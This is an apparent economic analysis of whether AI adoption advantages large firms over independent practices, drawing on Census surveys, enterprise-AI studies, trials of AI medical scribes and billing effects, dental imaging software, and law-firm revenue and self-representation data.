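Before November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about use "in any of its business functions", which also covers uses such as marketing and hiring. Measured adoption jumped from about 10% to about 18%, as Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment*.

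The new wording also made the gap between large and small firms look wider. In February 2025, under the old question, 11% of firms with at least 250 employees and 7% of those with one to four reported using AI, according to ITIF (2025), a technology policy institute. The increase from that four-point gap to today's 17 points doesn't show that large firms have pulled further ahead, because the question changed. Among the largest firms, Willison's figures rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% in February 2026, and most of that rise probably came from the wording.

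A large firm has more functions in which somebody might use AI, so it has more chances to answer yes in this survey. If every worker had a 5% chance of using AI, independently of colleagues, 19% of four-person firms would have at least one user, as would nearly every 250-person firm. Most large firms still answer no, presumably because whoever fills in the survey reports only official use or doesn't know what colleagues do. A gap between large and small firms in this survey therefore doesn't show that a professional in a large firm is more likely to use AI than one in a small firm.

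In October 2026 the Census Bureau changed the question again, after a presidential order, and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The new wording seems to have made little difference. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows the national rate at 24.6% in the last survey with the old term, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. The health care rate fell three points when the wording changed, but it had also fallen three points between two surveys that winter when the wording stayed the same, so a single survey's figure for one sector is noisy.

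Other sources give much higher figures. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, based on data from Ramp, a corporate card and bill payment company. Ramp's customers have chosen a modern financial service, so they may be keener on new software than most firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of their firms used AI.

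Weighting explains some of the remaining difference. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56.2% of workers, according to Federal Reserve tables reported by TechInformed. A survey that gives more weight to large employers will therefore show much higher adoption than one that counts every firm equally. The equal count is more useful for judging the future of independent practices. Nonresponse may also skew all of these surveys. Only about 10% of businesses responded to the Census Bureau's AI supplement, a longer set of questions it asked last winter, although that still gave Bonney and colleagues data on 117,000 businesses.

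### Professional firms

According to WeWork's analysis, 37.6% of firms in professional, scientific and technical services used AI in July 2026. The category includes law, accounting, consulting, architecture and advertising, but not medical or dental practices. Most of these firms are presumably small, as in the economy as a whole, yet their adoption rate was close to the 38.8% for firms with 250 or more employees across all industries. Working in a document-heavy field seems to matter about as much for adoption as being large.

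Within professional services, larger firms still tend to use AI more. Bonney and colleagues report that 50–60% of very large firms in professional services, finance and information used AI last winter. TechInformed, citing Census data, puts the rate for professional services as a whole at about 33%. The gap is roughly 17 to 27 points, at least as wide as in the whole economy. But in finance and insurance, 62.7% of firms with 100–249 employees used AI in July, compared with 42.2% of larger firms, although these detailed figures rest on fewer responses.

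Among businesses that don't use AI, 61.6% told the Census Bureau that it wasn't applicable to their business, so cost doesn't appear to be what stops most of them. Some may be right that it isn't applicable, but an owner who has never had time to look into AI might give the same answer. For that owner, the obstacle is the time it takes to choose a tool, which doesn't shrink with the size of the firm.

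### Evidence from very large companies

Company records avoid some of the problems with surveys. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) matched customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's centrally managed version for organisations, to the accounts of US public companies. OpenAI employed or paid all five authors. Companies in the top quarter by revenue were 6.9 percentage points more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise than the rest, and those in the top 5% were 9.8 points more likely. These differences are large, given that only about 3% of the companies in the data had adopted it. The true share was higher, because the study used a random sample of OpenAI's customers to protect commercial secrets.

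The differences were slightly larger when Chatterji and colleagues compared companies within the same industry. By 2021, before the product existed, adopters had also accumulated more spending per employee on management, sales and administration. They may therefore have already covered some of the fixed cost of adoption by investing in managers and systems that could put a new tool to use.

Once they had adopted the tool, though, larger companies used it less, with fewer messages, fewer weekly users and less generated text per employee. This may be partly because a rollout to two departments covers a smaller share of the staff at a company with 50,000 people than at a smaller one. Adoption is still not a reliable measure of benefit, because a large firm can buy the tool years before most of its professionals rely on it.

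Companies that had adopted the product by June 2025 were generating roughly four times as much text with it by March 2026. If a firm paid by usage and grew at that rate, prices would have had to fall by three quarters to keep its bill flat. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user in the same company, while executives, founders and partners sent fewer. If the same pattern holds in the professions, a practice made up mostly of owners has fewer of the heaviest users than a firm with many juniors.

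We can't use the size results to compare a five-person practice with a 50-person one. The median company that hadn't adopted had 424 employees, so the study's small companies are larger than almost any independent practice. Chatterji and colleagues also counted only OpenAI's enterprise product. They left out companies that bought its other products, such as the cheaper ChatGPT Business, and couldn't see personal accounts or rival tools. They say the link between size and adoption could be steeper, flatter or differently shaped among small private firms.

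The companies in the S&P 500 share index are larger still. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score each company's annual reports from 1 (no AI use) to 5 (AI throughout the business). In 2025, 11% scored 5 and another 10% scored 4 (AI in regular production with an expected financial result). Two thirds of these companies were in technology. Ownership rules keep US law firms out of the index.

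Yu and colleagues also followed companies over time. Outside technology, companies had about 20% more employees when they scored 5 than when they scored 1, after allowing for general trends. In technology the difference was about 36%. Yu and colleagues think it more likely that size leads to adoption than the reverse. Large companies can spread the upfront costs, have more data and can afford failed projects. The result outside technology is also fragile, because only 19 of those companies reached the top score, and companies had slightly fewer employees when they scored 2 to 4 than when they scored 1.

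Adoption may also lower profits before it raises them. Outside the technology sector, companies that were piloting AI had profit margins 2.7 points lower than when they had none, while those with deep adoption had margins 12.6 points higher. A large company can absorb an initial drop more easily than a practice whose owners live on its profits. But the drop was smaller and no longer statistically significant when Yu and colleagues compared companies within the same sector and year, so it remains only a possibility.

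They found no clear link between AI and capital spending. They attribute this to most companies, even at this size, renting AI from a few suppliers and counting it as a running cost. If so, the largest firms' advantage would lie mainly in the work they do around the model, since any firm can rent the model.

### Do firms that adopt AI grow?

Most firms say AI hasn't changed how many people they employ. In the Census Bureau's survey last winter, 2.3% said AI had increased their employment over the previous six months, 2.0% said it had decreased it, and 95.7% reported no change. These percentages appear to cover only firms that use AI, because in an earlier round the share reporting a change was slightly larger than the share of all firms using it. Tabarrok notes that the answers were similar across firm sizes. Nine in ten executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey reported no effect on employment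 or productivity over three years. The executives surveyed expected AI to raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three.

Smaller firms can sound more enthusiastic about AI. Wheat and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Gusto, a payroll company, in which more than 80% of small businesses using AI reported productivity gains. A firm that saves an hour a week can report a gain, but the time saved may not increase its revenue. These answers also wouldn't show an effect on competitors, since the owner of a shrinking practice may not know that a rival's use of AI contributed to the decline.

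Bonney and colleagues find that firms using AI in more business functions or for more tasks report better business results, as do firms that invest in new ways of working. Firms that use AI in more functions also report job cuts more often. A firm could therefore gain clients without adding staff, and headcounts would not show that kind of consolidation. But the link between AI use and results is a correlation from a single period, and well-run firms may both perform better and adopt more AI.

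The evidence is stronger for an older kind of AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson, 2024) measured US companies' investment in AI during the 2010s by looking for AI skills in their employees' résumés. Companies that invested more grew faster, mainly by creating new products, and the growth was concentrated among larger firms. This method identifies companies that built their own AI systems, and the high fixed costs of doing so favour large firms. It would miss a dental practice that rents an AI scribe, because the practice employs no AI specialists.

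Cloud computing is a closer precedent for rented AI, and it worked out better for small and new firms. In *Economies Before Scale*, Jin and McElheran found that young US manufacturing plants that spent more on rented IT services performed better and were more likely to survive. Caldarola and Fontanelli also found that cloud services helped smaller French firms grow most. But a dentist who saves an hour a day has less room to grow than a factory that can sell nationwide, because the dentist can treat only a few more local patients.

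New firms seem to be adopting AI fastest. In Wheat and colleagues' data, 6.5% of businesses that opened in 2025 were already paying for AI when they started, compared with 1.2% of those that opened in 2019. The share paying for AI reached 10% after about six months in the 2025 group and after 77 months in the 2019 group. Some of that difference is timing, because ChatGPT did not exist during the 2019 group's first years. Kim and Koning, cited by Chatterji and colleagues, found that start-ups built around AI were smaller and had fewer layers of management than comparable firms.

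If new practices turn out the same way, AI could help a professional leave a large firm and open an office with fewer staff. That would work against consolidation even if large firms kept their lead in adoption. AI would do less for an established practice whose owner is 60 and doesn't plan to change how the office runs. Wheat and colleagues show when firms begin paying for AI, but not whether those firms stay open longer than others. The Census Bureau's surveys don't follow firms until they close or sell.

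## Does AI give large medical and dental groups an advantage over independent practices?

At current prices, a solo doctor can roughly recover the cost of an AI scribe, so the subscription itself gives large groups little advantage. They gain more from scribes that work inside their electronic health records, and possibly from billing insurers for more complex visits. If insurers respond by cutting everyone's payments, small practices that don't use AI would lose income without having gained any.

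### How a scribe works and what it costs

To use an AI scribe, a doctor starts a recording at the beginning of a visit. Speech recognition software turns the conversation into a transcript, and a language model turns the transcript into a note with the patient's history, the examination and the treatment plan. The doctor then corrects the note and signs it. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) describes a scribe called Abridge, which also draws on earlier notes and diagnoses in the patient's record. A doctor can highlight any part of Abridge's draft to see the matching part of the transcript.

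These drafts contain mistakes. In one example from KFF Health News, a note records a plan to refer the patient to a neurologist that the doctor may never have mentioned. Doctors are supposed to catch such errors, but the physician Robert Wachter said that "humans stink at maintaining vigilance over time."

Large health systems don't seem to get a lower price for AI scribes than small practices do. Health systems pay $1,200–3,600 per doctor a year, or $100–300 a month, according to Renard (2026), though they may be buying more features. Small practices commonly pay roughly $100 a month, and Mitchell (2026), in *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*, puts the cheapest commercial products at $99. Scribes used to be expensive, and *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* cites a study in which one cost $1,000 per clinician to set up and as much as $1,850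 a month to use. Doximity, an online network for doctors, offers a free scribe, which *Policy brief*, an article on scribes and billing, takes as a sign that basic transcription is becoming a commodity.

### Time and burnout

Two randomised trials compared AI scribes with ordinary note-taking. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, that randomly assigned 238 doctors to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival called Nabla or no scribe. Doctors with Nabla cut their time on notes by 9.5% relative to those without a scribe, while DAX made no clear difference. Doctors in both scribe groups used the tool in only about a third of visits.

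The other trial involved 66 doctors and other practitioners at the University of Wisconsin's health system. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* reports that they started using an AI scribe in three waves of 22, so researchers could compare those who had started with those still waiting. The scribe saved about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) of documentation a day, according to Consultant360.

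Doctors in both trials also reported less exhaustion. At UCLA, those with either scribe gained nearly three points more than the control group on a wellbeing scale that runs from 10 to 50. DAX users improved as much as Nabla users, even though they saved no measurable time. Perhaps talking to a patient is less tiring when the doctor doesn't have to type. But the doctors knew whether they had a scribe, and that could have influenced their answers.

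The most striking burnout figure has weaker support. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The study compared 263 clinicians before and after, without a control group. According to Yale Daily News' *AI notetakers reduce doctor burnout, Yale study finds* (2025), an Abridge executive organised the use of the company's scribe in the six health systems involved. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review of medical AI that includes 13 studies of scribes, rates the evidence that scribes save time as low certainty. It also notes that two products, Abridge and DAX, dominate the research on scribes.

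### Visits and billing

Three larger studies measured what doctors did with the time saved. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues) followed 8,581 clinicians at five academic health systems, 1,809 of whom got an AI scribe. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,565 doctors at one of those five systems, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Aslim and colleagues studied 1,868 doctors in a network of six hospitals that uses Abridge.

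The three studies compared changes among doctors who got a scribe with changes over the same months among doctors who didn't have one. None assigned scribes at random. Two measured output in relative value units (RVUs), the points that Medicare gives each service to set its price.

| Study | Time on notes | Extra visits | Extra billing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five academic systems | 16 minutes less per 8 hours of scheduled visits | 0.49 a week | $167 a month |
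| UCSF | – | 0.80 a week | 1.81 RVUs a week ($3,044 a year) |
| Six-hospital network | Fell sharply | 5–6 a month | About 35 work RVUs a month |

Rotenstein and colleagues found no significant change in work outside scheduled hours. Total time in the EHR fell by 13 minutes, slightly less than the drop in time on notes, so clinicians probably used some of the time saved for other tasks in the record, such as checking drafts or answering messages. Those who used the scribe for at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes on notes and saw one more patient a week, but only about a third of adopters used it that much.

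The gain reported from the six-hospital network is an outlier. Aslim and colleagues describe the increase of 35 work RVUs a month as about 21% of the earlier average of 226.8, but it is only 15%. Even 35 a month is more than four times the UCSF estimate. A long, complex office visit is worth 2.80 work RVUs and a short, simple one 1.30, so the reported six extra complex visits and three upgrades from simple to complex would add only about 21 of the 35 work RVUs. More procedures could account for the rest, but the smaller estimates are a safer basis for predicting what an independent practice would gain.

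Other reports are similarly mixed. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarises a study in which scribes modestly reduced documentation time but made notes longer, which may slow the next reader. *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* (Bruce, 2026) reports that after-hours charting there fell by up to 16.6%. *What 103 physicians really think about AI in medicine* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that 42% of scribe users in a poll of 103 doctors said they saved no time. The poll's sponsor, Heidi, is a scribe company and had no obvious reason to want that result.

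### Can a solo doctor recover the cost?

The $167 a month from the five academic systems comes to about $2,000 a year. After paying $1,200 a year for a scribe, a solo doctor would keep about $800. With its margin of error, the estimate ranges from $87 to $248 a month, so the doctor could lose about $160 a year or gain as much as $1,780.

If extra billing came to $3,044 a year, as UCSF's figure suggests, the doctor would keep about $1,840 after paying for the subscription. The $3,044 assumes 52 working weeks, and with 46 the doctor would keep about $1,490. If the subscription cost $3,600 a year, the top of Renard's price range, the extra billing wouldn't cover it in either case.

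The time saved is worth more than the added billing. A doctor who sees patients for 32 hours a week, 46 weeks a year, would spend about 41 fewer hours a year in the electronic health record, worth about $6,200 at $150 an hour. But the saved time brings in money only if the doctor uses it to earn more, and the billing estimates already include the extra visits.

Suppose choosing and setting up the scribe takes 20 hours a year, a fixed cost of $3,000. If only the extra billing counts, a practice needs about four doctors to break even on the five-system estimate, or two on UCSF's. If the owner also values the saved time at $150 an hour, a solo practice comes out well ahead. Whether scribes favour large groups therefore depends heavily on how owners value their time.

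All of this is extrapolated from academic doctors, who see about 20 patients a week, according to Rotenstein and colleagues. A busy private doctor writes many more notes and could save more. Private doctors also pay for staff and supplies out of any extra billing, so not all of it is profit.

Digital Health Insights reports an argument that large systems can recoup the cost of AI subscriptions because the gains add up across thousands of clinicians. But these systems also pay for thousands of subscriptions, so their size helps only with fixed costs.

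### Who has adopted AI?

In the AMA's 2026 survey, 81% of doctors used AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023, according to Healthcare News' *AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows*. That figure covers much more than AI scribes. In a survey by athenahealth, an EHR supplier, 36% of respondents used an AI scribe (HIT Consultant, 2025).

Doctors in small organisations seem warier of AI. In a 2026 athenahealth survey, 65% of doctors at large organisations were comfortable with AI, compared with 43% at small ones, HIT Consultant reports. The figures come from a supplier and measure comfort rather than use. A solo doctor may be less comfortable because they have no colleague who already knows how to use AI.

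Nearly two thirds of US hospitals with an Epic EHR used an AI scribe in 2025, and adoption was higher among larger hospitals and those with better operating margins. Adoption differed more by ownership (about 70% of nonprofit hospitals and 29% of for-profit ones) than by location (65% in metropolitan areas and 54% elsewhere). Many for-profit hospitals belong to big chains, so being part of a chain doesn't guarantee early adoption.

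AMA's *Ready for health AI?* says that most organisations let doctors opt in to AI scribes, because the tools are "pricey" and organisations don't want to pay for ones that go unused. In Aslim and colleagues' network, 56% of doctors used the scribe within a month of getting access, and nearly all did within 14 months. Doctors at the affiliated hospitals adopted it about as fast as those at the main one. This suggests that smaller sites can adopt quickly once someone else has paid for the tool and connected it to their records. Joining a hospital system is one way to get that help, but a good software supplier could provide it too.

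### Scribes inside the record

Abridge comes in two versions. With the standalone version, the doctor reviews the draft in a separate application, then sends it to the patient's chart or copies it over section by section. The other works inside Epic, so the doctor starts recording in Epic's phone app and the draft appears directly in the chart.

An AI scribe may save no time if the doctor has to move its notes into the EHR by hand. Suppose this takes an extra minute per visit for a doctor with 20 visits a day. Those 20 minutes are more than the 16 minutes that Rotenstein and colleagues found clinicians saved on notes. All five health systems in their study used Epic, so a solo doctor using a minor vendor's EHR can't count on the same savings.

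EHR suppliers, including Epic and athenahealth, have begun to offer their own AI scribes. These scribes come already connected to the EHR for every customer, so a small practice avoids the fixed cost of connecting one. That should narrow the gap between large and small customers of the same supplier.

AI tools built into electronic health record (EHR) systems could widen the gap between large groups and independent practices. Epic sells mainly to large organisations, so independent practices benefit only if their own suppliers build something as good. An EHR supplier could also make it harder for other companies' AI scribes to access its records, leaving a small practice to choose between an inferior built-in tool and the expense of switching its whole system.

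### Billing for more complex visits

American doctors bill most office visits at one of five levels of complexity, and the doctor's note has to justify the level. An AI scribe that captures more of the conversation can support a higher level. Sometimes this corrects underbilling, and sometimes it raises the price of the same care for no good reason.

Insurers and health systems disagree in public about which is more common. Caroline Pearson, who runs the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), told Trang (2026) about a PHTI meeting and said that both sides accept in private that scribes are raising billing levels. Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026) reports that the consultancy PwC expects employers' medical costs to rise 9% in 2027 and lists providers' AI documentation among the largest drivers.

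The size of the increase is uncertain. PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026) describes a health system whose monthly revenue per clinician rose by $1,004 after it introduced a scribe, six times the estimate from the five academic systems. The $1,004 figure comes from a report hosted by Suki, the scribe's supplier. Axios describes Suki's gains as up to $1,000, so this is probably closer to a best case than a typical result.

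Suppliers now advertise such gains. *Policy brief* quotes a 2025 announcement by the scribe company Ambience Healthcare that promoted its effect on "revenue-cycle performance". Large groups may benefit more from these features because they already employ billing specialists who can set them up and defend the results in an audit. A solo doctor using a free scribe may get the note without the extra revenue.

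Insurers have responded by lowering payments for some visits that doctors bill at a high level, a practice called downcoding. PHTI warns that this could hurt practices without AI. If a large group uses AI to raise its billing by 5% and an insurer then cuts everyone's rates by 3%, the group still ends up 1.9% ahead, while an independent practice that changed nothing loses 3%. Small practices might then have to adopt AI to keep their income steady.

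The evidence for this harm is thin so far. PHTI's evidence that small and independent providers lag is federal data on hospitals' use of predictive AI, which is a different technology. Some insurers target doctors who bill at higher levels than their peers, which should spare practices whose billing hasn't changed. Holmgren and colleagues found no increase in denied claims at UCSF, but their data end in April 2025, and claims that insurers pay at a lower level don't count as denials. Several insurers have since paused or withdrawn their new policies after doctors and state regulators objected.

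### Insurance authorisation

AI may help small practices more than large groups with prior authorisation, in which an insurer must approve a treatment in advance. Four large insurers require it for more than 5,000 procedure codes between them, but only 3% of those codes are on all four lists, according to PHTI. A large group can employ people who know each insurer's rules. In a small practice, the owner or receptionist has to look them up, so software that finds the rules reduces a fixed cost.

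AI can also draft appeals, which many practices don't have time to write. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of Medicare, doctors and patients appeal only 12% of denials but win 82% of those appeals. The unappealed denials are presumably weaker cases, but if appeals of them succeeded half as often, another 36 of every 100 denials could be overturned.

That benefit may shrink as insurers automate their side. Participants in PHTI's workshop described "bot wars", in which the two sides' software exchanges more and more messages about the same request. Each round of submission costs a provider $20–30 and an insurer $40–50. If AI halved the cost of each round but tripled the number of rounds, the total cost would rise by half.

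Some companies are trying to settle requests during the visit instead. In a pilot at Cleveland Clinic, a large hospital system, the health company Optum reported 88% fewer appeals, though this is its own figure. A federal rule could spread the benefits more widely. From January 2027, it requires many public and subsidised health plans to let doctors' software look up the plans' requirements and receive decisions electronically. Small practices will still depend on their EHR suppliers to use this.

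### X-ray software in dentistry

Dental AI often analyzes X-rays, marking possible decay and measuring bone loss around the teeth, and the dentist decides whether to treat. Suppliers such as Overjet and Pearl sell to both chains and independent offices, and Overjet also sells to insurers. An office with digital X-rays already has the necessary images, so adopting the software should be much easier than replacing a records system.

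A chain can do more with the results, though, than an independent owner, who mainly gets a second opinion and a picture to show the patient. A chain with 200 offices can compare what the software flags with what each dentist treats, then retrain the outliers or set targets. This could catch disease that some dentists miss, but it could also push dentists towards unnecessary treatment.

Suppliers promote the software partly as a way to get more patients to accept treatment. That would raise revenue in an office of any size, but more treatment doesn't prove that diagnosis has improved, because a coloured box around a tooth may persuade a patient to accept a filling whether or not the tooth needs one.

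### Sales, closures and patients who go elsewhere

None of these scribe studies links AI adoption to practice sales or closures. They took place inside large health systems, so they don't cover independent owners' decisions about whether to sell. The financial losses from not having a scribe also look too small to force many sales. On the estimates above, a solo doctor without one gives up roughly $800–1,800 a year in net billing. By comparison, Medicare's higher hospital rates could be worth about $49,000 a year to a cardiologist.

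Burnout might matter more than money. An AI scribe that makes the work less tiring could persuade a practice owner in their sixties to keep practicing for a few more years. It could also draw a young doctor to a hospital job if the hospital's scribe is well-integrated and the local independent practice doesn't have one like it.

AI could also take patients away from practices of every size. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The system can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah already let another company's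 AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications.

A few hundred acne patients won't affect any dermatologist's income much. But if such services spread to more conditions, practices could lose many of their quick, simple visits. A large group could shift its doctors to more complex work or offer a similar service under its own name, while a solo doctor would have fewer ways to replace the income. Care could become more consolidated without anyone buying a practice, because one company's software can serve patients across a state.

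## Has AI moved legal work towards larger or smaller law firms?

So far, AI hasn't clearly moved legal work towards larger or smaller firms. In 2025 the largest US firms raised their prices and billed about the same number of hours, while midsize firms gained hours. But clients began moving work to cheaper firms well before generative AI. Most solo lawyers and small firms now use AI, though they are only about half as likely as the largest firms to report that it has raised their revenue.

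*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) combines a model of how clients divide up legal work with US data on courts, lawyers' jobs and law-firm revenue. Zhang, Esposito and Yang all work for micro1, a company that publishes tests of legal AI. The court, employment and revenue figures come from public records and other companies, so those tests don't affect them.

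### Clients who forbid AI

The break-even formula assumes that a firm can use a tool on all its work. Law firms often can't, because some clients forbid AI or require their consent first. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a client allows AI on a matter only if the expected benefit outweighs the expected harm, which grows with the amount at stake. Suppose AI would save a client $5,000, but the client thinks it adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the whole amount at stake. The client would allow AI in a $1 million dispute, where the expected loss is $1,000, but forbid it in a $50 million one, where the expected loss is $50,000.

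High-stakes clients also have the most reason to hire a premium firm, since even a slightly better chance of winning is worth a lot to them. A premium firm may therefore be able to use AI on only a small part of its work, while a cheaper rival can use it on most of its own and can also win some of the premium firm's "flexible" matters, where the client allows AI.

In the earlier example, a firm needed ten professionals to break even on a tool with a fixed cost of $60,000. If clients forbade AI on the work of four in five of its lawyers, the firm would need 50. A firm with 1,000 lawyers would still be far above that number, so client bans reduce a large firm's advantage but don't necessarily reverse it.

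This part of the model is still a hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues have no data on which clients forbid AI, and they leave the link between high stakes and bans for others to test.

### Higher prices on fewer hours

A better rival normally forces a firm to cut its prices. In this model, the premium firm's most profitable price can rise instead, even as the firm loses work. If the premium firm hasn't adopted AI itself, its best price p* exceeds its hourly cost m by

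$$p^* - m = \frac{D_B + D_F}{\lambda_B D_B + \lambda_F D_F}$$

D<sub>B</sub> is the firm's hours on restricted matters, where the client forbids AI, and D<sub>F</sub> is its hours on flexible ones. λ<sub>B</sub> and λ<sub>F</sub> measure how quickly the firm loses each kind of work as it raises its price. The markup is one divided by the average price sensitivity of the firm's work. When rivals take flexible work, the remaining work is less price-sensitive on average, so the firm can charge more for it.

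Suppose a premium firm has costs of $500 an hour and bills 500 restricted hours and 500 flexible ones. If it raises its price by $10, it loses about 2% of the restricted hours and 5% of the flexible ones. Its most profitable price is $786 an hour. AI then makes the rival's service on flexible matters worth $110 an hour more to clients. The premium firm's most profitable price rises to $833, and its hours fall from 1,000 to about 680, two thirds of them restricted. Despite the higher price, its profit before overheads falls from about $286,000 to $227,000.

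The result depends above all on Zhang and colleagues' assumption that clients who allow AI are more price-sensitive than clients who forbid it (λ<sub>F</sub> > λ<sub>B</sub>). This doesn't follow from the rest of the model, and if the opposite were true, the premium firm in this example would cut its price. The firm must also have some work of each kind, and its own use of AI must stay the same. If it adopts AI as well, its lower costs on flexible matters tend to bring its price back down.

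### Rates and hours in 2025

The 100 US law firms with the highest revenue took in 13% more in 2025 than in 2024, and their hourly rates rose about 9%. Hours rose only 0.1% at the 50 of these firms in a Thomson Reuters sample. Midsize firms' hours grew roughly 5% in the second half of the year. Standard rates were above $1,000 an hour at the top firms and around $600 elsewhere, so clients had good reason to send routine work to cheaper firms.

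Measured in hours, work shifted away from the largest firms. It is less clear which way revenue shifted. The largest firms' revenue rose 13%, but a midsize firm with 5% more hours and a 7.3% rate increase, the average across Thomson Reuters' whole sample, would also have had almost 13% more revenue. Midsize rates probably rose less than 7.3%, because that average includes the largest firms. Even so, the 13% isn't good evidence that revenue grew faster at the largest firms than at midsize ones.

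Rising prices on flat hours match what the model predicts, but they don't show that AI was the cause. In the model, better rivals reduce a premium firm's profit, so the 13% growth must have come from something else. Adjusted for inflation, the top 100 firms' revenue was 11% above its 2010–2019 trend in 2025, but it was already 10% above that trend in 2021, during a boom in corporate deals and before ChatGPT existed.

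Average rates can also rise when no client pays a higher rate. If a firm charges $1,200 an hour for restricted work and $800 for flexible work, and bills equal hours of each, its average rate is $1,000. If flexible work shrinks to a third of the firm's total hours, the average rises to $1,067. Zhang and colleagues point out that we can't distinguish this effect from a real price increase using the published figures.

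If AI were taking work from large firms, their hours should have fallen most in the practices where AI performs best, such as patents and tax. Hours in those practices did fall, but much of the drop came by 2022. Across eight practices, the correlation between an AI model's test score and the change in hours was −0.65 for 2019 to 2022 and only −0.36 for 2022 to 2025. With so few practices, neither figure is precise, but they suggest that patent and tax work had begun to leave these firms for reasons other than AI.

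### Work that clients keep for themselves

Cheaper expertise could also let clients do without law firms. A company that brings a type of legal work in-house pays a fixed cost to maintain the skills, so it needs enough of that work to break even. Suppose the fixed cost is $150,000 a year, an outside firm charges $2,000 to review a lease, and an in-house lawyer can do it for $500. The company saves money by doing the work itself if it has more than 100 leases a year. If AI halves both the outside fee and the in-house cost per lease, the threshold rises to 200, because the company saves less on each lease. AI can therefore move work to law firms as well as away from them.

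There is little sign so far that AI has moved legal work in-house. Among lawyers employed in the private sector, the share working outside law firms rose from 22.8% in 2010 to 28.7% in 2019, but had barely changed by 2024, at 29.0%. Industries that adopted AI faster didn't hire noticeably more lawyers. In-house teams may still be doing more work with the same staff, which employment figures wouldn't show.

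The figures also stop in 2024, and AI has improved quickly since. The legal AI company Harvey designed a test made up of complete legal tasks, and the share of tasks that the best system got fully right rose from about 7% in May 2026 to 25% in October. A general counsel who saw no reason to replace outside lawyers in 2024 might decide differently now.

Individuals have changed their behaviour more than companies have, and individuals are the main clients of many small firms. In 89 federal court districts, the share of non-prisoner civil cases in which at least one side had no lawyer stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% for nearly two decades, then rose from 11.6% in fiscal year 2022 to 16.8% in 2025. Zhang and colleagues compared these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same districts, about nine in ten of which lack a lawyer, to remove the effect of changes common to everyone at a courthouse.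 Self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to the prisoners' petitions, or 5.7 after adjusting for earlier trends.

The rise was largest where people have to write their own complaint. The share of civil rights plaintiffs without a lawyer went from an average of 26% before 2023 to 38% in 2025. Small-claims filings in California, which need only a one-page form, didn't rise. This pattern fits the idea that people are using AI to draft their filings, though the court records don't show who used it.

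Many of the new litigants may otherwise have dropped their claims, so lawyers didn't necessarily lose those cases. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of non-prisoner cases in which every party had a lawyer grew by 21%, and household spending on legal services stayed above its pre-pandemic trend. Federal lawsuits are also a poor measure of the divorces, wills and house sales that many solo lawyers depend on for income.

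### The largest firms' use of AI

Among large firms, those with lower revenue per lawyer seem to have integrated AI better. The careers guide Chambers Associate sorted 64 firms into four tiers by how well their junior lawyers said they had integrated AI. Zhang and colleagues matched 41 of the firms to financial data. Top-tier firms averaged $1.30 million in revenue per lawyer, and bottom-tier firms averaged $1.61 million. The correlation between a weaker AI ranking and higher revenue per lawyer was 0.32, which is modest but unlikely to be due to chance.

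This fits the account in which elite firms gain less from AI because their clients restrict it. But these lower-priced firms aren't small. The top tier averaged about 2,030 lawyers per firm and the bottom tier about 1,410, so the ranking fits the fixed-cost account at least as well. The data don't include solo lawyers or small partnerships, so they can't show whether AI helps them compete.

### Solo lawyers and small firms

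Surveys fill part of that gap, although software companies run most of them. Large and small firms differed widely in the American Bar Association's 2024 survey, in which 46% of lawyers at firms with 100 or more lawyers used AI, compared with 18% of solo lawyers, according to ABA Journal.

Clio, which sells software for running a law practice, surveyed firms of different sizes for 2026. The table draws on Clio's *Small Law Firms Lag Larger Peers on Using AI to Grow Revenue*, the North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) and Law360's *Small Law AI Use Isn't Translating Into Revenue, Report Says*. The rate of AI use at midsize firms comes from a separate Clio survey.

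| Firm | Uses AI | AI has raised revenue | Hasn't changed its pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 71% | 32% | 86% |
| Small | 75% | 31% | 78% |
| Midsize | 86% | 39% | 51% |
| Largest | – | nearly 60% | 46% |

Small firms are now almost as likely as large ones to use AI, but far fewer of them report making money from it. Pricing is one likely reason. A solo lawyer who charges $300 an hour and uses AI to cut a five-hour job to three hours earns $900 instead of $1,500, unless other work fills the time saved. A lawyer who charges a flat $1,500 for the same job still earns the full amount and has two hours free.

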